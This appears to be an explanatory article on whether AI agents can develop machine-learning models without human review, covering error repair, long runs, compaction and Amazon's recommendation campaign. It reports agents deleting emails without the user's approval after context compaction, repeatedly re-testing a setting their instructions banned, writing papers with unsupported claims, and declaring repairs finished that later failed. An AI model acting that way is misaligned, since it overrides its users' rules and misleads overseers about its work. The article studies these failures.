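# Can AI agents develop models reliably without human review? Error recovery, compute time and verification

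## What does it mean to develop a model without human review?

Developing a machine-learning model is repetitive work. An engineer writes a training script, a program that shows examples to a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers until its predictions improve. The engineer runs the script, waits for minutes or weeks, reads the results, changes something and starts again. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents took over much of this work, and some now run unsupervised for hours or days. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to write files and run commands, reads the output and decides what to do next. Whether people can rely on a model made this way depends partly on how good the agents are and partly on what "without human review" means, since a person can step in at several different points.

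### The basic loop

The simplest working example is *autoresearch*, about 630 lines of Python that train a small language model on a single graphics processor (GPU). Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, released it in March 2026. According to Karpathy (2026), only three files matter. `prepare.py` fetches the data and contains the scoring code, and it stays unchanged. The agent may change anything in `train.py`, which contains the model and the training procedure. The person writes `program.md`, a page of instructions in plain English.

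One iteration, meaning one round of changing the code, training a model and scoring it, goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the instructions, the current script and the record of earlier attempts, and picks a change. It might raise the number of layers in the network from eight to ten, or rewrite the rule that adjusts the network's numbers during training.
2. It edits `train.py` and runs it. Training stops after five minutes by the clock, whatever the change was.
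3. The script prints a score and a few other figures, such as peak memory use, and the agent reads them.
4. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the new script. If not, it restores the old one. Then it starts again.

At five minutes each, the agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The fixed time makes results comparable across experiments, but not across different types of GPU. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in one two-day run, the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied those 20 changes to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster.

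The score is "validation bits per byte", the number of bits the trained model needs to encode a sample of text, divided by the text's length in bytes. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits, so a lower score is better. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 0.991 for Karpathy's starting script. After 24 hours of training time, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had lowered it to 0.977 on average. A fairly small flaw in the measurement could account for this improvement of about 1.4%.

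Larger systems keep the same loop but change how the agent waits. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (August 2026), a case study, the agent submits one training job to a computing cluster and ends its turn, and the system wakes it when the job finishes. The researchers allowed only one experiment at a time, which was slower but gave each result a single cause that the agent could reason about. Agents in *Athanor* (2026), a system for the later training stages of language models, write small programs that monitor the training log and wake them when a given event appears.

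### What the agent sees and what it does not

The evaluator is the code and data used to score a trained model. In autoresearch, the evaluator is in `prepare.py`, and only a written instruction keeps the agent from changing it. Karpathy advises users to start a coding agent and "disable all permissions", which in practice turns off the prompts for a person's approval before each command. Other systems use technical restrictions. In *HarnessTTT* (2026), a system that searches for better programs on scientific problems, the tools that the model writes can access the task only through an interface that blocks access to the evaluator's code, the correct answers and the network.

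Autoresearch computes its score on validation data, meaning data whose scores the agent sees and uses to choose between candidates. *Autoresearch*, programmerraja's guide to the code, explains that this data is one fixed file that the script never uses for training. This prevents the model from memorising the answers, but the agent can still pick, out of a hundred candidates, the one that happens to suit this particular file. To guard against this, someone has to keep back a second set, the held-out test data, and use it only to judge the final choice.

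Autoresearch has no such second set, though Karpathy's trial on the larger model partly served the same purpose. Benchmarks usually have one. In AutoResearchExam, a set of 29 machine-learning tasks from Bespoke Labs, agents spend 24 hours improving their validation scores, and graders rank them on hidden tests. *Athanor* used a held-out suite that the agents did not even know existed.

The incumbent, which some teams call the "champion", is the best model or code so far, and each new candidate has to beat it. *HarnessTTT* points out that the incumbent's score can never get worse as long as the evaluator stays fixed, because the loop discards everything that scores lower. A steadily improving curve is therefore a result of this rule and is not, by itself, evidence that the agent is getting better at proposing changes.

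A language model agent always runs within a harness, the ordinary software that supplies the model's tools, memory, limits and order of work. Autoresearch has hardly any harness of its own. A general coding tool runs the commands, the version-control program Git restores old scripts, and `program.md` describes the loop in prose. Other harnesses can include several cooperating agents with separate roles. Bespoke Labs warns that the choice of harness can change results significantly, so a published success rate applies to the model and harness together.

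### Errors with and without a message

Suppose the agent doubles the number of examples that the GPU processes at once, and the GPU runs out of memory. The program stops within half a minute with an error message, which makes this a runtime error. In the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, 5% of trials ended in runtime errors when Claude Opus 4.6 edited the code, and 12% did when a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, edited it. Such crashes waste time but are easy to detect. A crashed candidate has no valid score, so it cannot become the incumbent, and the agent can use the error message to find out what went wrong. The system in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) logs crashes and gives its agents this information for the next proposal, with no person involved during the search.

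A silent error lets the program finish and produces a wrong or misleading result. Autoresearch produced a small one. In a Hacker News thread that simonpure opened in March 2026, a reader noticed that the last "improvement" on Karpathy's published chart was only a change of random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. The script ran correctly and the score was lower, so the loop kept the change, although the training method was no better.

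The two kinds of error can occur at very different rates. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an older test of 102 data-analysis tasks in which a Claude model debugged its own programs. When the best of three attempts was counted, 92.2% of the programs ran properly and 32.4% did the task. The model is now several generations old, but the results still show why "the agent fixed all its errors" and "the agent got the right answer" need separate evidence.

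### Where a person can stand

A person can review the work at five points. An overnight run of autoresearch fills them like this:

| Point of review | What the person decides | In an overnight autoresearch run |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and the evaluator | What counts as better, on which data, within what budget | Karpathy chose the score; the user writes the instructions |
| Approving code before costly training | Whether a change is safe and worth the computing time | Nobody; the agent runs its own edits |
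| Watching the run | Whether to stop, repair or redirect it | Nobody |
| Accepting the finished model | Whether the gain is real and the model good enough | The user, who reads the log in the morning |
| Releasing the model | Who may use it, and for what | Does not arise |

"Removing human review" can mean taking the person away from any of these, and whether that is safe may depend on which one. Karpathy deliberately designed the run to proceed without a person. His `program.md`, quoted in Verdent's guide to the script, contains the instruction: "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue."

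Approval of code matters more with agents than with earlier automated machine learning (AutoML), which searched a fixed list of options, because an agent can write arbitrary code (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *AutoResearch at Production Scale*). This freedom does not guarantee better models. On the autoresearch task, Ferreira and colleagues found that the best of the older methods, searching over just 14 settings, did as well as the code-writing agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. But a reviewer who has read the 14 settings and their permitted ranges has in effect seen every candidate in advance, which is impossible when the agent has yet to write the code.

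*AutoRL* (2026) uses agents to manage reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. Researchers ordinarily monitor this kind of training throughout. Here, four agents monitor the optimization, the model's sampled outputs, the evaluation scores and the efficiency of the hardware, while others investigate problems and intervene. The researcher still specifies the starting model, the training data, the objectives, the budget and the tools that the agents may use (the first row of the table), but no longer has to watch the run (the third row).

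*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and agentic search, rates how autonomously AI carried out each task in the model's development, on a scale whose top level, L5, is full autonomy. Running and monitoring experiments and deployment engineering were rated L4, which means that the AI planned and carried out the work within goals set by people. Designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm was rated L2. The other seven tasks were rated L3, where consequential decisions need human approval. These ratings are the team's opinions of its own project, and the scale doesn't measure the quality of the work. They suggest that a single label such as "autonomous" would describe the project badly.

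Human review can also be partial. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves every consequential action before it runs, from a person on the loop, who watches a dashboard and steps in only for exceptions, and a person out of the loop. Of the agent loops the study collected, 36% included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, involved money or affected a live system. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a system that takes a research project from the reading to the finished paper, offers seven settings, ranging from approval at every stage to no approval at all. Another setting stops for approval only after the literature search, at the design of the experiments and at the final quality check. Its designers reason that approval at every step uses up the time that automation saves, but that a few decisions depend heavily on expert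 judgment.

A person may also hold one of these positions in name only. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that approval is meaningful only if the approver understands the system, and found a significant fall in the rate of human review comments in open-source AI projects. Reviewers may have commented less because the code was cleaner. Even so, a recorded sign-off is weak evidence that anyone examined the work.

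### Three kinds of task

Most of the evidence on what agents can do unsupervised comes from tasks with a fixed score. Someone has already chosen the goal, a program does the grading, and the agent only has to improve the score. Examples include Autoresearch, the 75 data-science competitions of MLE-bench, and PostTrainBench, in which agents have a limited time to improve small language models on question-answering tests. These tasks are easy to repeat and their grading is objective, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent would choose a sensible goal itself.

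Building a production model is harder to score. The model has to serve real users, improving one measure of quality may worsen another, and one training job can occupy many GPUs for most of a day. The main evidence on production models comes from Chandran and colleagues, who describe Amazon's twelve-week deployment of autoresearch-style agents in its book recommendations.

In open-ended research, the agent must also decide what to test and what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in August in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question, plus computing time for experiments. It did all the engineering without human help and wrote a paper on each question, which the original paper's authors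 then graded. They clearly rejected both of the agent's papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had proposed much the same directions as the human authors, but it tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as findings. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different harness, had nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run the test on more papers and with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

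## Can agents repair their own syntax and runtime errors?

Agents that run on strong models now repair most errors that stop a program, usually within a few attempts. These include syntax errors, which break the rules of the programming language and keep the program from starting, as well as runtime errors. Agents still fail to recover some experiments. In one system, the share lost ranged from 3% to 55%, depending on the model and the task.

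### The repair cycle

Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHALAB*, describe a typical repair in AlphaLab, a research system from the bank Morgan Stanley. A forecasting experiment feeds the GPU 128 examples at once, each with a long history, and runs out of memory. An agent reads the log, finds the cause, cuts the number of examples to 32 and submits the job again. Other systems go through much the same steps:

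1. **Execute.** The harness runs the program, often on a small sample first, so that a fault appears before the expensive training begins.
2. **Capture the message.** When a Python program crashes, it prints a traceback, which lists the chain of calls that led to the fault and ends with the type of error and a short description. The harness passes this text to the model.
3. **Diagnose.** The model works out the cause, which may lie far from the line where the program stopped.
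4. **Patch.** The agent edits the code, installs a package or changes a setting.
5. **Rerun.** The program runs again. A different message from a later line often means that the first repair worked and the program has reached the next fault.
6. **Stop.** After a set number of attempts, the harness gives up on this version and moves on. AlphaLab allows two repairs.

Programs written by agents routinely crash. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 497,056 programs that agents had written for 17 of the MLE-bench competitions, including the ones that failed. They sorted the outcomes into 82 categories, one for clean runs and 81 for different kinds of failure.

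Most of these crashes take little compute time, because a failing program usually stops within seconds while a working one trains to the end. To exploit this difference, Ko and colleagues trained a small model to predict a program's output without running it. The model correctly predicted the type of error, or that there was none, for 86.4% of new programs. Their system used these predictions to skip many real runs. It was more likely to run programs predicted to crash than those predicted to succeed, since a real crash takes seconds and provides the exact error message needed for the repair.

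### Easy and hard messages

Python checks a file's syntax before running any of it, and the error message gives the file and line. When a package is missing, the message names the package, and an agent with command-line access can install it with one command.

A GPU memory error is less helpful because the cause could be the size of the model, the number of examples processed at once, the length of those examples or another program on the same GPU. The crash may also come late, when the program reaches an unusually long example. The obvious repair, processing fewer examples at once, can change the experiment, because a network that trains on 32 examples at a time learns differently from one that trains on 128. AlphaLab's agent avoided this with gradient accumulation, which adds up the corrections from several small batches before applying them to the network. An agent that only reduced the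 batch size would have fixed the error but tested a different training method without noticing.

In distributed training, several GPUs or machines train one model together and exchange results at every step. If one process dies, the others wait for it, and the log may fill with timeout messages from working processes. Reproducing the fault also ties up many GPUs. LinkedIn's agents therefore repair a new model on a single GPU, with a sample of the data, before distributed training begins (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle*).

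Changes in software libraries also cause trouble, because a language model learns each library from code written before its training ended. If a newer version has removed a function, the model still writes calls to it. The error message identifies the missing function but often not its replacement, and an agent that starts a new experiment is likely to repeat the mistake.

*XStack* (2026) tested an extreme form of this in November. Each agent had to move 20 machine-learning code repositories to a different stack of software and hardware. In the first phase, 47% of the failures were faults in the migrated code, including crashes and programs that ran but missed the required result. In the second phase, agents could no longer choose the wrong experiment, but their average pass rate on TPUs, Google's AI chips, was only 31%. About half of the failures were code that crashed or missed the required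 result on a machine the agent had set up itself.

### AlphaLab's losses

An AlphaLab user supplies a dataset and an objective in plain language. The agents explore the data, build their own evaluator and then run up to 50 experiments on four GPUs. A Strategist agent proposes experiments. Each Worker agent does a single job, either writing an experiment, analysing its results or repairing it. An ordinary Python program without a language model manages the queue. It puts repairs first, because a successful repair keeps the computing time already used from being wasted. If an experiment still fails after two repairs, the program marks it as permanently failed.

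Another agent, the Supervisor, looks for causes shared by several failures. When more than 40% of recent experiments have failed, it reads their logs and adds a warning to a file that every agent receives. In a campaign to write fast GPU programs, the error rate passed 45% within the first 15 experiments because the Workers were all passing inputs in the wrong form. The Supervisor added a note about the correct form, and the error rate fell below 10% within three experiments. Without the note, each Worker would have had to find and fix the mistake itself.

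The Supervisor did less well on electricity forecasting with GPT-5.2. PyTorch 2.9.1, the standard library for training neural networks, had removed some features that GPT-5.2 kept using. The Supervisor documented the changes, and later experiments avoided those errors, but memory and import errors kept the overall failure rate at 55%.

| Task | Model | Share of experiments lost | What the count includes |
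|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model pretraining | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% (1 of 37) | Leaves out 14 cancelled experiments |
| Language-model pretraining | GPT-5.2 | 38% (17 of 45) | 12 cancelled experiments and 5 with failed training |
| Traffic forecasting | Both | Under 5% | No breakdown |
| Electricity forecasting | GPT-5.2 | 55% | No breakdown |

For pretraining, the table shows only the failures that remained after repair. Hogan and colleagues count experiments that "produced no valid metrics", and a crashed experiment had two chances to be repaired before it was counted. First attempts must therefore have failed more often than the table shows. The electricity figure probably also leaves out repaired experiments, since it covers a whole campaign with the same repair cycle, but it has no stated definition.

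The gap between 3% and 38% exaggerates the difference between the models, though. GPT-5.2's figure counts failed repairs together with experiments that the Strategist cancelled because they no longer seemed likely to help, while Opus's figure leaves out cancellations. When cancelled experiments are excluded for both models, GPT-5.2 lost 5 of 33 (15%), compared with 3% for Opus. The 15% could be too low, because some of GPT-5.2's cancellations may have followed crashes. The comparison is also uneven because Hogan and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort in most campaigns.

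A high failure rate does not always mean a poor final model. A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran 76 pretraining experiments, and 49 of them either crashed at the start or trained so badly that the score was meaningless. Its best result was still 0.869 bits per byte, better than GPT-5.2's 0.970, though Sonnet had more experiments to choose from. The loop keeps only the best candidate, so failed experiments waste time and money but do not worsen the final result.

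### The arithmetic of retries

A limit of two repairs may seem strict. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, and that the attempts are independent, so that one failure tells nothing about the next. The repair fails only if all *k* attempts fail, which has probability (1 − *r*)^*k*. The chance of success within *k* attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*.

With *r* = 0.6, this gives 84% after two attempts and 97% after four. With *r* = 0.3, it gives 51% after two, 76% after four and 97% after ten. By this calculation, even a mediocre agent will repair nearly everything if the harness allows enough attempts. More attempts do sometimes help. At LinkedIn, the median model took four rounds of generating, checking and repairing, so AlphaLab's limit would have cut off at least half of them.

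But the formula assumes that every fault is equally hard, when some are harder than others. Suppose two thirds of the faults are easy, with an 85% chance of repair at each attempt, and one third are hard, with a 10% chance. The average for a first attempt is still 60%. After two attempts, however, the agent has repaired about 72% of the faults, instead of the 84% the formula predicts, and after four, 78% instead of 97%. After ten attempts it has repaired only 88%, because the easy faults are fixed early and almost all the later attempts go to the hard ones.

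An agent's attempts to fix the same fault also depend on each other. The agent reads much the same error message each time and starts from the code its last attempt left, so whatever misled it before can mislead it again. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, met this problem when they used GPT-5 to generate practice tasks for research agents. When a task's code failed, their program asked the model for new code, choosing at random whether to include the error log. They found that always repairing from the log "tends to lock onto a flawed code skeleton", while always starting over without it threw away useful work. Mixing the two produced more working tasks, but repeated debugging still never produced a working task for 359 of the 914 candidates (39%). If the attempts had been independent, enough of them would have rescued nearly all of these.

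Weaker models can get stuck completely. Cai and colleagues sorted the final failures of several agents by cause. Small open models of the Qwen family mostly failed through editing loops, in which the agent repeats the same kind of useless change until it reaches its limit. Raising the limit would only make the loop longer. GPT-4o and GPT-5 avoided these loops and typically failed by producing a program that ran but scored below the starting version. Errors that the agents could not debug made up a small share of all failures.

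After training on recorded attempts by GPT-5, the small models escaped the loops and tried other approaches. Their most common failure was then an answer in the wrong format. This suggests that a model can learn when to abandon a repair separately from learning how to write code.

Sometimes many failures share a single cause, which may lie outside the experiment. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) reports 240 trials of Karpathy's pretraining task, of which 151 crashed with runtime errors. These included all 120 trials in one arm of the study and an entire series of 30 in the other, while only one of the remaining 90 trials crashed. If each trial had crashed independently with a probability of 63%, the overall crash rate, the chance of a particular series of 30 failing completely would have been less than one in a million. Something must therefore have broken each affected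 series as a whole. The study could not identify the cause and does not rule out an infrastructure fault.

In AlphaLab, a repair caused one such series of failures. Late in GPT-5.2's pretraining campaign, a Worker fixing one experiment introduced an indentation error into a file that all the experiments shared, and experiments 43 to 50 then failed one after another. The Supervisor corrected the error, but by then the campaign had used up its budget. Letting a repair agent change shared code can thus turn one lost experiment into eight. LinkedIn's agents may also propose repairs to their harness, but those changes go through ordinary code review and tests first.

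### Diagnosis before repair

If an agent keeps failing because it acts on the same wrong diagnosis, it may help to make it consider several. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system built on this idea. SAGE first checks whether a failed run produced any measurement. If it didn't, the program itself is probably broken, and SAGE sends it to a separate code-repair process.

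If a run produces measurements that look wrong, such as a score that never changes, the model proposes three to five competing explanations and must cite evidence from the run for each. A separate instance of the model rates how serious and how well supported each explanation is. A fixed rule, rather than the model, then chooses an action based on the top-rated explanation, so the same diagnosis always leads to the same response. SAGE may refine the method, redesign the experiment or, at most twice in a run, abandon the hypothesis.

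Ma and colleagues compared SAGE with a simpler version that wrote a single free-form critique after a failure and then revised its work, at most twice. Both used the AutoResearchClaw harness with the same model and budget limits. On 12 research topics, mostly in machine learning and statistics, the simpler version obtained usable metrics on five (42%) and SAGE on 11 (92%).

One of the simpler version's failures was a syntax error. The model had left a few sentences of introductory prose at the top of the program file, and the one revision that followed did not remove them. Few errors are easier to fix, so the failure must have come from the way the cycle handled it.

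The improvement is real but smaller than it looks from the two percentages. Two of the simpler version's seven failures came from infrastructure faults, such as a failed call to the language model. Without those two topics, the simpler version succeeded on 5 of 10 and SAGE on 9 of 10. "Usable" is also a low bar, since one relevant measured number was enough. Only four of SAGE's 11 recovered topics passed its final quality check without a flag.

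SAGE also differs from the simpler version in its code-repair path, so it is hard to tell how much the competing explanations contributed. When Ma and colleagues removed the explanations and kept only the code-repair path, an AI judge scored the resulting papers between 0 and 6 out of 10, compared with 5 to 8 for the full system. This supports their design, but the scores measure the quality of the papers, not the rate of repair.

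SAGE failed once, on a statistics topic. When it ran out of attempts, it stopped and wrote no paper. The simpler version wrote one anyway, with claims that its results did not support. A repair limit protects the user only if an agent that reaches it reports the failure.

### From the first AI Scientist to late 2026

The AI Scientist, released by Sakana AI in 2024, was an early attempt to automate research from the idea to the finished paper. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it independently with GPT-4o, using experiments on a simple recommendation algorithm that did not need a GPU. Five of the 12 experiments (42%) never ran because of coding errors, although the system could revise its code up to five times. It often cycled through flawed versions of the same code.

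Beel and colleagues also noticed that the system's edits shrank from an average of 529 characters in the first round to 21 in the fifth, which they took as a sign of limited adaptability. But those averages cover only the seven experiments that ran, and working code needs few further changes, so the shrinking edits are weak evidence of how well the system repairs errors.

Other agents of the time had similar problems. In *EXP-Bench* (2025), a test of agents on AI research experiments, 29% of execution failures came from problems in the software environment, including missing packages as basic as PyTorch. Another 24% came from faults in scripts, such as an unrecognised model name or a missing file.

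Both the models and their tools have improved since. The AI Scientist could only rework a template through a separate coding assistant. AlphaLab's agents have a full command line, so they can install packages, inspect files and test parts of a program separately, and they can look up a library's current documentation on the web. Together, better models and better tools have made a large difference, though no study here separates their effects. Claude Opus 4.6 lost one experiment in 37 on a harder task that required GPUs, and the agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested on Claude Opus 4.8 did all its own engineering over six days.

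*RECLAIM* (September 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. Of its 400 runs, 24 ended because the agent could not build the software or install what it needed, and another 31 failed before producing any number. Weaker models account for many of these 55 runs (14% of the total), and Qwen3.6-27B alone had 19 of the 31. Far more runs went wrong after the code worked, including 76 in which the program ran but the result fell outside the accepted range and 63 in which the agent rebuilt the method but never checked the outcome.

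The newest models still fail often when the fault is hard to find. *Incident-Arena* (October 2026) tests agents on repairing faults planted in computer systems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the first attempt in 59% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. These tasks are harder than fixing the usual crash in a training script, because the agent has to locate the fault, leave the rest of the system alone and make a repair that lasts. In 782 of the failures across all models, the repair was working when the agent declared it finished, but failed after a restart or the next event that triggered the fault. A training script can also pass its rerun and fail later, for example if the agent has lowered memory use enough for the first few batches but not for a longer one.

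## What breaks in runs that last for hours or days?

A mistake in a five-minute experiment wastes at most five minutes. When each experiment takes most of a day and the search runs for weeks, one fault can waste a night of computing on several GPUs, and the agent may have lost track of what it tried at the start. The fullest account of such runs comes from Amazon, where Chandran and colleagues described in September 2026 a twelve-week campaign on book recommendation in which agents ran more than 220 experiments with Karpathy's loop.

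The campaign covered two systems that different teams had developed independently. The slow system learns an embedding for each book, a list of 128 numbers that places it near books the same customers are likely to buy. Each iteration trains on several GPUs for 9 to 19 hours, and the agent may rewrite the whole training script. The score, Recall@6, measures how often the six books nearest to one a customer bought include that customer's next purchase. Engineers had reached 3.79% with four engineer-weeks of manual work.

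The fast system gives each book a short code, in which the first part stands for a broad cluster of similar books and the later parts for narrower ones. The main score, weighted coherence, measures how similar the books within a cluster are. The agent may change only the settings and the network's architecture. An iteration takes 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. A slow iteration costs about 760 times as much as a fast one, yet the same four problems appeared in both systems.

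### Infrastructure faults

Some iterations fail because of the machines and services around the experiment rather than the idea being tested. In the slow system, 18% of iterations failed this way. In the worst run of the fast system, 11 of 30 iterations (37%) did. These 11 failed in a row because the evaluator could not process a batch of codes ten times the usual size within its ten-minute limit, and the failures continued until a person stepped in.

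Other faults waste time without stopping the program. In the slow system, the code should have divided the work among several GPUs, but a mistake left one GPU processing 70 million texts alone for more than ten hours.

Amazon's remedy was a second agent, the Code Fixer, which reads each script before the script runs and rewrites the faulty parts. In its first deployment it corrected 14 latent bugs in a single pass. Four could have exhausted the GPUs' memory, and three misused multiple GPUs. Another three, such as layers that did nothing, would only have wasted computation. The other four affected data loading and scoring.

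In an earlier design, a Reviewer described the bugs and the Researcher, the agent that writes the scripts, was supposed to fix them. This handover failed. The Reviewer returned malformed messages 14 times in a row, and the Researcher put the same forbidden file operation back into the code six times over four iterations. The later design avoids the handover because its Code Fixer edits the script directly.

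Checking the code cannot prevent a network failure or a broken machine. A retry often works after these faults, but retrying a faulty script only repeats the failure. *AgentX* (2026), a system for industrial recommendation models, therefore classifies each failure before responding. An ordinary program reads the beginning and end of the log, and up to 64 fatal-error lines from the middle. It abandons an experiment immediately if the fault would recur, for example if training has produced invalid numbers. It retries once if the log has stopped updating or the infrastructure has aborted the job.

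An agent that misclassifies a problem can also discard a good idea. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Meta's ad-ranking system, the agent mistook temporary infrastructure problems for unstable training and dropped viable candidates. This is harder to notice than a crash because the log records the idea as a failure.

### Forgetting

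In Amazon's fast system, training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) made the model overfit, which means it learned the training examples too closely to do well on others. The instructions in `program.md` said this and told the agent not to test 100 epochs again. The agent still tested it at least six times over several runs, reasoning each time that the circumstances had changed.

Long runs go wrong partly because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session nearly fills the window, the harness replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth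 about two were missing.

Earlier compaction made little difference to task scores for the two large-context models that compacted often enough to test. The agents could reread their work from disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In real user sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In six-day research runs, Kirgis and colleagues also saw agents lose track of instructions after compaction.

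This suggests keeping the rules in a file that the agent rereads, but Amazon's ban was already in such a file. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested how much a reminder helps, using agents that cleaned up an email inbox and needed the user's approval before deleting anything. None of 100 sessions contained an unauthorized deletion before compaction, but 30 did afterwards. Restating the rule immediately after the summary reduced that number to 13. For a setting as simple as the number of epochs, a harness could refuse to start any job that breaks the rule, whether or not the agent remembers or obeys it.

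Amazon moved its findings to permanent storage outside the model, so that each new training job started with what earlier ones had found. In the fast system, a person edited this record between runs. Repeats became less frequent but did not stop, and the slow system lost about five iterations in total to configurations already recorded as failures.

*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment with AIDE, an agent that explores many versions of a program in parallel branches. Normally, one branch does not see the errors of another. The researchers added a shared list of bugs to the prompt for every new attempt, giving the code to avoid for each bug and, where known, a working replacement. The share of attempts that hit a bug already seen in the same run fell from 46% to 7.8%, and the number of runs that produced a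 valid result rose from 73 out of 90 to all 90.

These were two-hour runs with GPT-5-mini on small tables of data. The new version also abandoned branches that timed out, so the list may not explain all of the improvement. The list probably worked better than Amazon's ban partly because its entries were specific. An agent could still justify trying 100 epochs because it might work this time, but it has little reason to call a function that the list shows will crash.

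### Stagnation

An agent may also keep refining a design after it has stopped improving. In one run of the fast system, the agent spent five iterations in a row on the same architecture, and weighted coherence changed by no more than 0.008.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* describes the same pattern in a ten-week project on image recognition. The first 13 experiments brought most of the early progress. Six of the next 29 succeeded, adding an average of only 0.17 percentage points of accuracy each. During a later plateau, the agent wrote in its log that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", and then proposed another variation of the same design.

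The study attributes much of this caution to the loop's rule of keeping only improvements. A new design that needs several rounds of tuning may lose its first comparison with an existing design that is already well tuned. The agent also became more cautious after a bold idea failed. It got past its first plateau only after people gave it access to research papers and permission to change the model's code. The share of experiments that changed code then rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy on the same dataset rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. Several things changed at once, so the study cannot show which of them mattered.

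Amazon automated this kind of intervention in the slow system with a third agent, the Criticizer. It runs only when the best score has improved by less than 8% in relative terms over five iterations. It then reads the history and suggests a different direction in two to five sentences, with no code. The harness deletes this advice after the next success so that it doesn't keep influencing the search. Random variation had triggered the Criticizer when the window was three iterations, and a window of eight had wasted too much computing time.

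The Criticizer gave its most useful advice when the Researcher was recombining compressed features with less and less effect. It called this "an input representation problem" and recommended describing each book by the books customers bought with it. Recall@6 rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three iterations.

In the fast system, a person redirected the search between runs. The best weighted coherence, 0.735, came after a decision to combine the books' content with customer behaviour data. But the agent had already reached 0.691 in the first phase, before any redirection, compared with 0.348 for the hand-tuned model, so most of the gain did not depend on redirection.

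### Ignoring what an experiment costs

Amazon's agents chose experiments without weighing the likely benefit against the computing time. In the slow system, the agent proposed a type of network without mentioning that it needed much more GPU memory. In the fast system, the agent spent ten iterations on an additional training objective that barely improved the results.

Newer models do this too. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in November on simulated GPUs, which replay recorded training runs at their original speed and return the original results. One task was to choose among nine optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's numbers during training. Within half an hour, the results showed that eight of the optimizers could not meet the stated criteria. An engineer who stopped those runs early would have had the answer in 4.0 hours. Claude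 Opus 5.5 chose correctly but took 19.0 hours because it ran all 50 available training runs to the end. Its language-model usage cost about $2, but the GPU time would have cost about $520.

Across nine tasks, the agents used 52% of their GPU time for necessary work and 22% for unnecessary work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. Pakhomov and colleagues chose tasks on which waste persisted, so these shares do not describe research agents in general. Telling two of the models to keep every GPU busy raised their share of unnecessary work from 21% to 26%.

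A different harness helped more. Before any job runs, the agent must write a plan that states each job's purpose and which early results could rule out a candidate. An ordinary program then starts the jobs, calls the agent when a result needs judging, and cancels any jobs the agent's verdict makes unnecessary. Across five models, this removed 82% of the excess time. The reduction was about 90% for three Claude models but only 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers had tuned the harness on the same nine tasks they used to test it.

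### What Amazon gained

The slow system's best Recall@6 rose as Amazon gave the agent more freedom and then more help:

| Configuration | Best Recall@6 | Compared with hand-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned model | 3.79% | 1.00 times |
| Researcher changes only settings and architecture | 3.73% | 0.98 times |
| Researcher rewrites the whole script | 4.17% | 1.10 times |
| Researcher and Code Fixer | 5.48% | 1.45 times |
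| Researcher, Code Fixer and Criticizer | 6.90% | 1.82 times |

The table is not a controlled comparison, because its rows are successive stages of one campaign and each stage could build on earlier discoveries. A fair test would have started every configuration from the same script, given each the same number of iterations, and repeated each run several times. The two helpers also used Claude Opus 4.6, while the Researcher used the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, so some of the gain may come from the stronger model. The 6.90% score was from the best of 11 evaluation dates, and the average gain was 1.63 times.

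Chandran and colleagues reply that the Researcher alone stalled at 4.17% no matter how long it ran, and that the jump to 5.98% came directly after the Criticizer's advice. The helpers therefore probably had some effect, but its size remains unclear, especially for the later rise from 5.98% to 6.90%.

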